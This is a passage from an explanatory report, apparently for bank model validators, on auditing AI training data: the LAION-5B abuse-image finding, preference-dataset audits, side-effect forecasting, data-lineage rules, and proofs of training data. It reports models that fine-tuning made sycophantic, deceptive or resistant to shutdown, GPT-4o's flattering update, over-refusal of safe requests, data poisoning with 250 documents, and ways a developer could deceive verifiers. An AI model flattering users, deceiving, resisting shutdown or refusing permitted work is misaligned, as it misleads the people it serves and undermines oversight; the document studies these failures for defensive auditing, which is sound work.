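In the most serious discovery, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported in December 2023 that the image index LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*, the group found more than 3,000 suspected images, and 1,008 were confirmed. Fortune (2023) put the index at about 5.8 billion images, so the confirmed ones made up roughly one in 6 million.

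Child protection organisations keep lists of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known abuse images. One type, a perceptual hash, stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. Thiel checked LAION-5B against these hashes, then used the matches to search for similar images and ran classifiers to find new candidates. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, most US institutions can't legally view such images, even to verify them. The researchers therefore didn't look at them, and IT World Canada reported that a child protection organisation confirmed the matches where it could.

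Thiel told Tech Policy Press that the work began in about September 2023, so it took only a few months. LAION, the nonprofit that made the dataset, had published it in 2022, so the images went unreported for more than a year while developers trained models on the data. LAION knew of the risk. Before the report, one of its representatives had said in an online discussion that it tried to remove illegal material but could give no guarantee. The true number is probably higher, because the team checked only some of the files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023).

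This shows that a reviewer can find one bad item in millions. But Thiel started with a list of known images that other organisations had built over years. No such list exists for poisoned documents or for text that teaches a model to flatter loan officers.

LAION took the dataset down and later released a version without thousands of the links. A reviewer who examines the new version therefore sees cleaner data than the earlier models were trained on. People who downloaded the original may still have it.

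### Labelling every document

The figure of 86,000 years is for a human reader, and machines read much faster. Essential AI labelled all 23.6 billion documents in *Essential-Web v1.0* by subject, type of page, difficulty, quality and several other properties. It used a large language model to label about 100 million documents, then trained a much smaller model to imitate those labels. The smaller model labelled the whole corpus in about a week on 512 processors, or 90,000 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, that would cost $180,000, which a developer could easily afford.

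A validator can use these labels to estimate how much of the corpus is about a given subject. In the company's tests, the small model labelled 98% of pages from a hand-picked list of mathematics websites as mathematics, but only 0.5% of all documents. If it does as well on finance, she could quickly collect the documents about lending and read a sample of them. This would also help her estimate a document's share of the relevant data, as well as its share of the whole corpus.

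The labels for other properties are less reliable. Essential AI compared them with labels from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a version of Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement. The small model scored 0.88 for broad subject, 0.63 for the narrowest subject categories, and only 0.27 for whether a page contained errors from the conversion to plain text. For technical correctness it scored 0.72, although the large model whose labels it had copied scored only 0.52. That large a gap in the small model's favor is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of accuracy. The labels used for comparison also came from models rather than people.

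### Searching the whole corpus

If the validator knows which phrase to look for, she can search for it. Storage used to make this difficult, because a searchable index could be many times the size of the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text, using a method common in bioinformatics that compresses and indexes text at the same time. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine, and estimate that the whole of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days, or less than a day on 1,500 machines. Counting how often a short phrase appears takes under half a second, and counting a 1,000-character passage takes up to 25 seconds.

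They used the index to check whether public test questions had leaked into training data. They counted a question as leaked if at least 80% of its overlapping 50-character snippets appeared in the corpus. By this measure, DCLM-baseline contained 28% of a sample of questions from MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge. For most of the leaked questions across all the tests, the correct answer had leaked too. For example, one web page contained an MMLU question about what is likely to happen when a company extends its credit period from 30 to 60 days, along with the options and the answer. A bank that chose a model for its high MMLU score might therefore be relying partly on memorized answers.

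The search is case-sensitive and finds only exact matches, so it misses a reworded question or lending rule. It is also slow at finding documents that contain two separate phrases, which Kandpal and colleagues counted to predict whether a model knows a fact. An older version of the tool finds them efficiently, but its index takes up about six times as much space as the text.

### Fully open training sets

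Better tools don't help a reviewer who can't see the corpus. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published the whole training history, including the data pool, the final mixtures for each stage, the code, the training logs and intermediate versions of the model. A reviewer can find out which documents the team left out of the mixture, how often it repeated the others, and at which stage it used them.

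She could even change the data and train the model again. The researchers estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost about $2.75 million. That is too much for a bank with one question about credit memos, but a group of regulators or universities could pay for a few such experiments. The results would apply directly only to Olmo, because other developers use different filters and different later training.

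### Questions that need more than a searchable corpus

With an open corpus, labels and an index, a validator can find out whether a particular lending rule is in the training data, roughly how much of the text is about business loans, and whether her test questions have leaked. Neither the size of the corpus nor the 86,000 years prevents any of these checks.

Her questions about poisoned documents are much harder to answer. She can't search for a trigger phrase she doesn't know, and labels for subject and quality might not pick out a document that someone wrote to look ordinary. A developer could train a classifier to look for attacks, but that would bring back the problem of false alarms.

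The reviewer also can't tell from the corpus whether the model will point out accounts that don't add up. She might find 40,000 documents in which an analyst challenges a company's figures and 10,000 in which an analyst accepts them, but nobody has established how that ratio affects the credit memos a model writes.

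## Are fine-tuning and preference datasets easier to review?

The data from later training is easier for the validator to review. Fine-tuning and preference datasets usually contain between a few thousand and a few million examples, and researchers who study a single behaviour often fine-tune a model on about 1,000. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, a well-known preference dataset, has around 160,000 comparisons. At a minute each, one full-time reviewer could read them all in about a year and a half, or 20,000 of them in about two months.

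Fine-tuning and preference datasets are easier to review for reasons besides their size. Somebody picked the examples to produce a behaviour, so the validator can check them against that purpose. The examples also resemble the work the model will do, since a fine-tuning set for credit memos consists of credit memos. If the bank built the dataset itself, the validator can also question the people who chose and labelled the examples.

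### A review in six steps

Suppose a bank has 20,000 preference pairs for its writing tool: 12,000 pairs of replies to complaints and 8,000 pairs of credit memos. In each pair, a member of staff marked the better text. A validator could review them in this order:

1. She asks what the data should teach. "Better memos" is too vague to check, but "memos that point out figures that don't add up" is not.
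2. She finds out who or what wrote the texts, and who compared them. If two loan officers marked most of the memos, the tool will learn those two people's taste.
3. She reads the instructions that staff received and looks for cases they don't settle, such as a polished memo that misses a problem against a clumsy one that finds it.
4. She reads a random sample from each category. If property loans make up 2% of the memo pairs, 200 pairs drawn from all the memos would include only about four.
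5. She looks for contradictions by searching for near-identical pairs with opposite labels, and by asking a second person to mark a few hundred pairs again.
6. She uses a language model or another program to screen the whole dataset for patterns she missed.

Screening comes last because the reviewer can't tell whether a pattern is a fault until she knows the dataset's purpose. For example, a preference for short memos might be what the bank wanted.

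The second marking also shows how closely any scoring model could match one person's choices. Say two people disagree on 25% of the pairs. If each departs from a shared view equally often and independently, each does so about 15% of the time, because 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 is roughly 0.25. Even a model that had learned the shared view perfectly would then match either person's choices only about 85% of the time.

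### "The longer answer wins 62% of the time"

While screening the 20,000 pairs, the validator counts how often staff preferred the longer text. They did so in 12,400 pairs, or 62%. If length made no difference, she would expect 10,000, with a standard error of about 71. The actual count is about 34 standard errors higher, so the data favor longer text.

A reviewer can also use the data to predict something about the trained model. If the longer text was preferred in 62% of pairs, then under the formula developers commonly use for preference data, a scoring model given only which text was longer would score the longer one higher by ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. Training a language model to get high scores would then favor longer text.

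The finding doesn't show that the credit memos will get longer, however. The 62% is an average, and the two kinds of text might look like this:

| Type of text | Pairs | Longer text wins |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to complaints | 12,000 | 70% |
| Credit memos | 8,000 | 50% |
| All | 20,000 | 62% |

Length made no difference among the memos. The tool may still write longer memos, because training on complaint replies can also affect how it writes memos, but she would have to test that.

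The finding also doesn't show that staff like length for its own sake. The longer reply might win 88% of the time in the half of the complaint pairs where only it offers the customer a remedy, but 52% of the time in the other half, where both replies or neither offer one. That would mean staff mostly wanted a remedy. The scoring model could still learn to use length as a shortcut, and adding words would then raise the score of a reply that offers no remedy.

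She also can't calculate how many words the training will add, because that depends on how long the model's answers already are, how hard the developer trains it to raise its score, and whether there is a penalty for length. But unlike the line about forum text, this finding lets her predict that the tool's answers will get longer, and the obvious test is to compare their length before and after training.

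### An audit of the helpful-and-harmless dataset

A reviewer could have found the main problems with Anthropic's dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models, from the instructions and a small sample. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic made it. For the "helpful" part, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the "harmless" part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm because it wanted more varied conversations. One worker tried to provoke the model by asking what it would write in alphabet soup.

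Chehbouni and colleagues read a random 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred conversations in the harmless part. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but had been preferred because the alternative was worse.

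Only one person classified each conversation, so the percentages depend on individual judgments. But a reviewer wouldn't have needed precise figures or 4,200 conversations to see that "preferred" didn't mean "harmless". A sample of 200 would have included about 87 harmful winners.

The researchers then chose three small, old models with no earlier safety training and trained them on the data. After training on the helpful part alone, GPT-2 refused almost no unsafe requests. After training on the whole dataset, it refused 61% of them, but also 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its answers, up from 0.1%, often because the model claimed not to understand the question. Chehbouni and colleagues attribute this to the many failed answers among the preferred answers. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the refusal rates are mainly of historical interest. A reviewer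 who had noticed the failed answers could still have predicted the direction of the change.

### Preferences that nobody thought to look for

A reader can spot a harmful answer in a single pair, but a preference for longer answers shows up only across many pairs. The validator found that preference because she thought to count words.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a list of suspected features. It turns each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists into simpler parts, describes each difference using about four features out of 32. A language model then puts each feature into words, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. A logistic regression estimates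 how each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets. One came from LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Another was Community Alignment, a collection of conversations about users' values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
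| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Helpful-and-harmless | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena's voters disliked refusals, while Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred them for violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix such datasets, and opposite preferences can then cancel out in the average. A validator should therefore check each source separately before checking the mixture.

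A reviewer could easily misread the result on sustainability in such a table. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is unlikely to explain why the answers lost. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the answers lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. But a model trained on the data might learn to avoid the subject altogether, even in a memo about a loan on contaminated land.

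The best evidence that these features matter comes from an experiment that reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which a refusal had most clearly lost to an unsafe answer. A scoring model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in 8.9% of cases in a safety test, where guessing would get 25%. With 1,000 labels reversed, it picked the safe answer in 46.2% of cases, and its other scores hardly changed. The experiment did not test a model that writes answers.

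The method is also incomplete, since its features captured only about two-thirds of what an ordinary scoring model could learn about people's choices. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. An older approach, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), turns preference data into written principles that a reviewer can check for bias, but in Movva and colleagues' comparison it found fewer preferences and missed the preference against refusals.

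For the credit memos, their most useful idea may be that a dataset can't measure a preference for a behavior if the two answers in each pair never differ in it. The validator wants the tool to question accounts that don't add up. Of the 8,000 memo pairs, perhaps only 300 contain one memo that questions such accounts and one that accepts them. If staff preferred the uncritical memo in 190 of the 300, or 63%, she has found a serious problem before anyone has trained on the data. If there are no such pairs, the preference data can't directly teach the tool either habit, and the bank should collect pairs that differ in this way.

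### Forecasting a side effect

None of this would reveal an effect outside the dataset's own subject, like the broad misbehaviour that training on flawed code can cause. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one way to look for such effects before training. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Software can extract the vector from a plain-language description of the trait, such as "flatters the user".

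To screen a dataset for a trait such as flattery, a reviewer compares how high its answers and the model's own answers score on the vector for that trait. If the training memos average 0.9 on the flattery vector and the model's own memos average 0.2, fine-tuning will probably make the model more flattering. She can also read the highest-scoring memos first. But she needs access to the model's internal activations, and she has to name the trait in advance.

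In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the side effects of fine-tuning without examining the model's internals. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 failures, such as deception or flattery, became clearly more common. They then asked forecasters to predict the results from the data. They measured success as the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case in which the failure became clearly more common than to one in which it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

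Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when Chen and colleagues simply showed them examples and asked, while the researchers' own system scored 0.80. In that system, a language model searches the dataset and rates how strongly it encourages the failure in question and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour in general. A logistic regression, the scorecard's method, combines these ratings with how often the failure usually appears and how prone the model already was to it. The result is more convincing because the test used new datasets and stronger models than those used to build the system. However, the researchers tested only fine-tuning sets of 1,000 examples and measured failures with multiple-choice questions.

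People seem to be poor at predicting the side effects of fine-tuning datasets. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, gave machine learning researchers small datasets that looked ordinary but had known side effects. Choosing from eight possible effects, the researchers picked one that the dataset caused in 63% of trials. Guessing would have succeeded 50% of the time, because most datasets had several effects. A leading language model succeeded 86% of the time.

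The study used datasets chosen for their surprising effects, so it doesn't show how often ordinary datasets have such effects. Participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, while a validator could take days. Much of the language model's advantage came from answering "resists being shut down", an effect that two-thirds of the datasets shared. When Ye and colleagues counted only the main effect of each dataset, the model was right 57% of the time and the participants 21%. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The model was still clearly better than the participants, which supports using a language model for the last step of the review.

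### The same data in a different base model

A forecast about a dataset may apply only to a particular base model, the model that the developer starts from. Chehbouni and colleagues retrained their three models after removing every example whose prompt mentioned a group such as "Muslim" or "young". GPT-2's refusal rate on safe requests fell from 34% to 23%, but Pythia's rose slightly, from 16% to 17%.

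Differences between models aren't always this important. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model. Ye and colleagues tested their datasets on five other models, and 72% had the same side effect in all five. But this fell to 53% among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, where a validator most needs a reliable forecast. Some datasets also failed to produce their effect when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on them again.

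If the bank switches to a new base model but keeps its 5,000 memos, the validator's notes on the memos remain accurate, but she should repeat her tests of the tool because her conclusions about it may have become wrong.

### Ordinary data that weaken safeguards

Some of the ordinary-looking datasets in Ye and colleagues' study made models more likely to give dangerous advice. Resistance to being shut down was a more common effect. The researchers suspect this happened because fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with prompts about shutdown, which it had often answered with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. A bank might cause a similar change by fine-tuning a model on memos that always follow the loan officer's request, because the set would contain no examples of refusal, even though each memo may be fine.

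Content filters don't solve this. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. All of them had passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data, but training on them still made models choose more bad answers in the multiple-choice test. Removing the conversations that the forecasting system flagged reduced the effect in most cases, but in longer simulated conversations the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

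Such a change may not take much data. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that 2,000 examples were enough to shift how a model interpreted questions in either direction, and treats this as a sign that safety training can be fragile.

A recent commercial case is close to a bank's situation. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic found after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic dropped that training for the next version, Claude Opus 4.8. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model is much more honest when carrying out tasks but somewhat less resistant to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks removing the training probably also caused the drop in resistance. If so, the data had both useful and harmful effects,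 and a reviewer couldn't simply have classed it as good or bad.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

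This is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company didn't publish the data or an experiment that isolates the cause. The mechanism is plausible, though, and would be hard to catch by reading the data. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply two points higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The ratings are the same in both cases, so a reviewer would also need the weights to tell which reply scores higher overall.

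OpenAI did review the finished model before releasing it. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead. Asking users didn't help, because their approval had helped cause the problem. A bank that asked loan officers to rate a memo tool could make the same mistake, since officers who want a loan approved may give the best ratings to favourable memos.

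### Training data that don't exist yet

A validator who reviews the data before training can at least read thumbs-up ratings, but she can't read the answers a model trains on in reinforcement learning, because the model writes them during training. With 10,000 prompts and eight answers to each prompt in each of 50 rounds, the model would train on 4 million answers.

She can read the prompts, the scoring rule and some answers from the starting model, but those answers may be a poor guide to later ones. Suppose 1% of the starting model's memos flatter the loan officer, and the scoring rule slightly favours flattery, so that each round of training multiplies the odds of a flattering memo by 1.2. After 25 rounds, about half of the memos would be flattering. Real training is less regular, but a small bias in the scoring can build up in the same way.

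A scoring model adds another difficulty because it was trained on comparisons between older answers. In the helpful-and-harmless dataset, many of these pair a harmful answer with a nonsensical one. A modern model rarely writes nonsense, so those comparisons are of little use for predicting which of its answers people would prefer. Preference data that was once representative of a model's answers may stop being so as the model changes.

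If the bank runs the training itself, the validator can review the data as the model produces it. She could read 200 memos from each round and count the flattering ones. She would expect about two in the first round, which would be easy to dismiss, and about twelve after ten rounds, which would be a good reason to pause training and examine the scoring rule.

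## What would bank data-lineage rules require of training data, and could anyone check the records?

Every data review depends on the validator having the right file. If the team trained the memo tool on a different version of the memos than she read, her notes don't describe the model's actual training data. Banks already have rules for tracing data from source to final use, although supervisors wrote those rules with loans and trading positions in mind.

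### The 2013 principles

The best-known rules are in the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), which bankers call BCBS 239. The committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, wrote the principles in response to the financial crisis that began in 2007, when many banks couldn't quickly add up their exposures (the amounts they stood to lose) across business lines and legal entities.

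Suppose a construction company owes 40 million to a bank's German branch. The bank's London trading desk holds 25 million of the company's bonds, and a Spanish subsidiary has guaranteed another 15 million of its debts. The bank could lose 80 million if the company fails. But if the three offices record the company under three different names, someone has to match the records by hand to find the total, and the company may fail before they finish.

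The committee addressed eleven of its fourteen principles to banks. The first six cover the data themselves:

1. Governance: the board and senior management approve the bank's arrangements, pay for them and know their gaps. Independent staff with expertise in IT and data validate them.
2. Architecture: the whole group uses consistent definitions, with common identifiers for customers, accounts and legal entities. Every set of data has an owner.
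3. Accuracy and integrity: controls are as strong as those for accounting data. Staff reconcile the data with their sources and document any manual steps.
4. Completeness: the data include all material exposures, including guarantees and others that don't appear on the balance sheet, and the bank explains any gaps.
5. Timeliness: the bank can produce up-to-date totals, and can do so very quickly in a crisis.
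6. Adaptability: the bank can answer unplanned questions, such as how much it has lent in a given list of countries as of a given date.

The next five are about the reports that managers receive, and the last three are for supervisors. A bank can hardly reconcile figures with their sources and document every step without tracking lineage, though the committee didn't use that word.

The principles also apply to a bank's key internal risk models and to outsourced work. They therefore already cover the data behind a model for calculating capital, but probably not the data behind a tool that drafts replies to customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's November framework mentions lineage for AI systems only as something that data governance "may address".

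### Ten years after the deadline

The largest banks had until January 2016 to comply. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports that supervisors, using data from June 2022, rated only two of 31 such banks fully compliant with every principle. No principle had full compliance at all 31 banks.

Most of the ratings were 3 or 4 on a four-point scale, where 3 means only minor work remains. But the average rating rose only from 3.14 in 2019 to 3.17 in 2022, according to the consultancy PwC, and at that rate the average bank would need about 80 more years to reach 4. Banks may have improved somewhat more than the ratings show, because supervisors in some countries had begun to inspect them more closely and so found more problems.

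GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, said the job was still not done ten years after the deadline. The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), which reports the outcome of its yearly review of large euro-area banks, called progress on risk data "slow and insufficient". A fifth of the new governance measures the ECB imposed on banks that year concerned risk data.

The 2026 review covered 108 banks and found the same weaknesses. Bentzien (2026), in the German news report *EZB*, lists them as poor data quality, weak IT architecture and too much reliance on manual processes. Becker (2026), in *EZB*, another German report on the review, adds that the ECB imposed about half as many new measures as in 2025. The drop isn't clear evidence of improvement, because the ECB has been concentrating on the most serious weaknesses.

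### Why lineage is hard even for numbers

The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) still describes lineage as a challenge for banks. Their data are spread over many systems, some of them old, and a figure's path changes whenever someone changes one of those systems. Mapping the paths and keeping the maps current takes a lot of staff time.

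People also make changes outside the main systems. The ECB's *Sound risk data reporting* (2025) describes inspections at about a third of the banks the ECB supervises directly. The first inspections found insufficient lineage, and manual corrections that staff had to keep repeating because nobody fixed the error at its source. For example, an analyst who spots a wrong figure might correct it in her own spreadsheet every month. Anyone tracing the figure back would reach her spreadsheet but find no explanation for the change.

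Small gaps add up. If a figure passes through eight systems and staff document each handover 95% of the time, they can trace only 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of figures all the way back. (This assumes that the gaps are independent of each other.)

Banks have also been able to delay the work. The Basel Committee found that banks often underfunded their programmes, and that supervisors mostly responded with letters and demands for independent reviews. Supervisors very rarely used stronger measures, such as limits on dividends.

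Lineage could be easier to record for a new training dataset than for a bank's old systems, even though text is messier than a table of loans. A team starting from scratch can do nearly every step in code, and the code can write a record each time it runs. The Olmo 3 team published its data pool, final mixtures and code, which shows that this is possible for a corpus of 6 trillion tokens. Reconstructing a record is much harder for a dataset that several people assembled by hand two years ago.

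### The principles applied to training data

No supervisor has said how BCBS 239 would apply to training data, but a bank could translate the eleven principles like this:

| Principle | Meaning for training data | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance | A named person approves each dataset, and someone independent checks the record | Yes |
| 2. Architecture | Each document keeps one identifier through every copy and edit | Yes |
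| 3. Accuracy and integrity | Counts agree from step to step, and nobody alters a file without a record | Integrity does; accuracy only partly |
| 4. Completeness | The record includes every source | For the list of sources, but not for their contents |
| 5. Timeliness | The team can quickly find every model that used a given file | Partly |
| 6. Adaptability | The team can pull out all documents from one source or customer | Yes |
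| 7. Accurate reports | The dataset's description matches the files | Yes |
| 8. Comprehensive reports | The description covers everything that matters | No, because nobody knows everything that matters |
| 9. Clear reports | The validator can understand the description | Yes |
| 10. Frequency | The team updates the description for each new version | Yes |
| 11. Distribution | The validator receives the description, and customers' details stay confidential | Yes, within one bank |

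The accuracy requirement applies only partly to training data because the Basel Committee defines accuracy as close agreement between a record and the value it should represent. A loan balance has a correct value, which the bank can check against its accounts. A forum post about credit scores has no such value. The validator can check that the team copied the post faithfully, but the post may still contain bad advice. Integrity, which the committee defines as freedom from unauthorised changes, applies to any file.

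Completeness has a similar difficulty. The bank's exposure data should include every loan it has made, so a missing loan is an error, but there is no equivalent list of what a training corpus should contain.

The largest gap is in aggregation, which is the purpose of the bank rules. A bank can add exposures of 40, 25 and 15 million to get a total exposure of 80 million. A developer can add up documents or tokens, but the total doesn't measure their effect on the model.

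For the same reason, it is hard to decide which training data need the most detailed records. Bankenverband (2026), the association of German private banks, argues that banks don't need the same depth of lineage for all data and should concentrate on the data that matter most to managers and supervisors. This is reasonable for loan data, but a validator can't rank training documents by importance in advance, since 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour in a 13-billion-parameter model.

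The Basel Committee's test of materiality is more flexible than a fixed percentage. An omission is material if it would have changed a decision, and banks have to consider more than the number or size of the exposures they leave out. Under this test, a validator could treat 250 documents as material, but the test wouldn't help her find them.

### A lineage record for 50,000 transcripts

Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune a language model to draft replies to complaints. It has transcripts of 50,000 telephone complaints, including what its staff said to each customer. The team's lineage record might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

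| Step | Transcripts left | Owner | Code version | Hash of resulting file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract transcripts from the call system | 50,000 | Customer service | extract 2.3 | 7c1e… |
| Remove 3,100 for lack of consent | 46,900 | Privacy office | consent 1.1 | b04d… |
| Drop 1,400 duplicates | 45,500 | Data team | dedupe 4.0 | 2fa9… |
| Fine-tune the model | 45,500 | Model team | train 1.8 | e86b… |

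A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and the one in the last row was calculated from the finished model.

With this record and the files, the validator can answer some useful questions:

- Did the team remove everyone who hadn't given consent? She can run the same version of the consent code on the first file and see whether she gets the second.
- If a customer withdraws her consent in June, which models did the bank train on her transcript?
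- If a programmer finds a bug in dedupe 4.0, which models might the bank need to retrain?
- Whom should she ask why 1,400 transcripts counted as duplicates?

She might also notice that the team looked for duplicates only after the consent check, among the 46,900 transcripts that remained. If the call system had stored a call twice and marked the missing consent on only one copy, the other copy would still be in the training file. To check, she can compare the 3,100 removed transcripts with the 45,500 that the team used. If the bank had to delete the removed transcripts for privacy reasons, she can compare their hashes instead, although this finds only exact copies.

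The record also starts too late. Each transcript began as a telephone call, which a speech-recognition model turned into text. If that model makes more mistakes with some accents, those mistakes entered the data before the first recorded step. In its 2024 reviews, the ECB found the same weakness in many banks' data governance, which didn't cover the whole process from data capture to the final report.

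None of the validator's questions was about what the model will do. She can't tell from the record whether it will promise refunds that the bank doesn't owe, or dismiss a customer who has reported a fraud. Two sets of 45,500 transcripts could have lineage records with the same counts, owners and code versions, even if staff in one set apologise and fix the problem while staff in the other talk customers out of complaining. The hashes would differ, so a validator could see that the files weren't identical, but not which one she would want to train on.

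Datasheets include questions about how people collected the data and what the data should not be used for. A lineage record is narrower, but more of it can be checked.

### Hashes and signed logs

SHA-256, the usual method for calculating a hash, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing one comma in one transcript produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. If the validator calculates the hash of the file she reviewed and gets 2fa9…, she knows it is the file in the third row.

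A developer can also use hashes to prove that a particular document is in a dataset without revealing the others. It hashes each transcript, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The developer publishes the final hash before anyone asks about a document. To prove later that a transcript is among the 45,500, it has to show only 16 other hashes, because 16 rounds of pairing can cover up to 65,536 transcripts. For a corpus of 10 billion documents, 34 hashes are enough.

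If the developer first sorts the transcripts' hashes, it can also prove that a transcript is absent by showing the two neighbouring entries that its hash would fall between. But this proves only that an exact copy is absent, because a version with one extra space has a different hash and would be somewhere else in the list.

A signed log protects the record itself. Each owner signs an entry with a private key, a secret number only she should have, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, so if someone later changes the 3,100 to 2,100, every later entry stops matching. The team could still rewrite and re-sign the whole log, so it should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the team, such as the validator.

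These methods are reliable and need little computation, but the model team could still log one file and train on another. The record would then be false even though every hash and signature was valid.

### Proving which data produced a model

To close that gap, a reviewer needs evidence that connects the file to the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this a "Proof-of-Training-Data", defined as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model's parameters.

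The most direct way to check the records is to repeat part of the training. Suppose the developer saves 101 copies of the model at equal intervals, dividing the training into 100 segments. The verifier picks some segments at random, trains from the saved copy at the start of each one on the developer's declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. If the developer used undeclared data in ten of the 100 segments, repeating five segments would catch it about 42% of the time, and repeating 25 would catch it about 95%.

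Repeating a quarter of the training is affordable for a small fine-tuned model, but for Olmo 3, whose full training would cost about $2.75 million, it would cost nearly $700,000. The repeated segments also rarely match the originals exactly, because processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. The verifier has to allow for small differences, and a dishonest developer might be able to hide a small change to the data among them, such as a few poisoned documents.

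Choi and colleagues add two methods. In the first, the developer commits to its random seed before training and can later prove that it used that seed. Without that commitment, the developer could try many seeds and pick one that suited a false account of the training. In the second, the verifier looks for temporary overfitting. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and the advantage then fades. If the developer claims to have used certain transcripts in segment 40, the model saved at the end of that segment should be unusually good at predicting them.

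In experiments, these procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all the known attacks on proof of learning, an earlier and related idea. But people who want to deceive a verifier can invent new attacks once they know how she checks. The second method also works only for passages the verifier already has, so she can use it to test whether the declared data were in the training set, but not to discover an undeclared document she has never seen.

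Hardware attestation needs less repeated work. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a processor. When training starts, the processor calculates hashes of the program and the data and signs them with that key. When training ends, it signs the hash of the finished model. A verifier can check the signatures with the manufacturer's public key without seeing the data, which may matter to a developer that wants to keep its corpus secret.

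She still has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machines. She also needs to know what the signed program does, because a program could read the approved file and then fetch more text from somewhere else. Large models train on thousands of processors, and the signed record would have to cover all of them. Attestation can't be added after training, so it can't help with models that already exist.

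If the bank fine-tunes the model itself, it is much simpler for the validator to run the training code herself on the file with the hash 2fa9… and approve the model that comes out. She then doesn't need to prove anything about the team's version, because the bank won't use it.

### Guessing from the finished model

Sometimes a reviewer has only the finished model and a document she suspects was in the training data. Membership inference is a family of methods for guessing whether it was. Most of these methods rely on models assigning higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The reviewer measures the model's average penalty per token on the document, compares it with the penalty expected for similar text outside the training data, and flags the document if its penalty is unusually low.

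Suppose the validator wants to know whether the team left out the 3,100 transcripts that lacked consent, and her test flags 30% of the transcripts the model trained on and 10% of those it didn't. If the team left out all 3,100, the test should flag about 310 of them, with a standard error of about 17. If a tenth of them were in the training file, it should flag about 372, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

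So even a weak test can show that something went wrong with a large group of documents, but it is much less reliable for a single document. The model would have trained on only about 93 of those 372 flagged transcripts. If a customer asked whether the bank had used her call, a flag would therefore be wrong about three times out of four.

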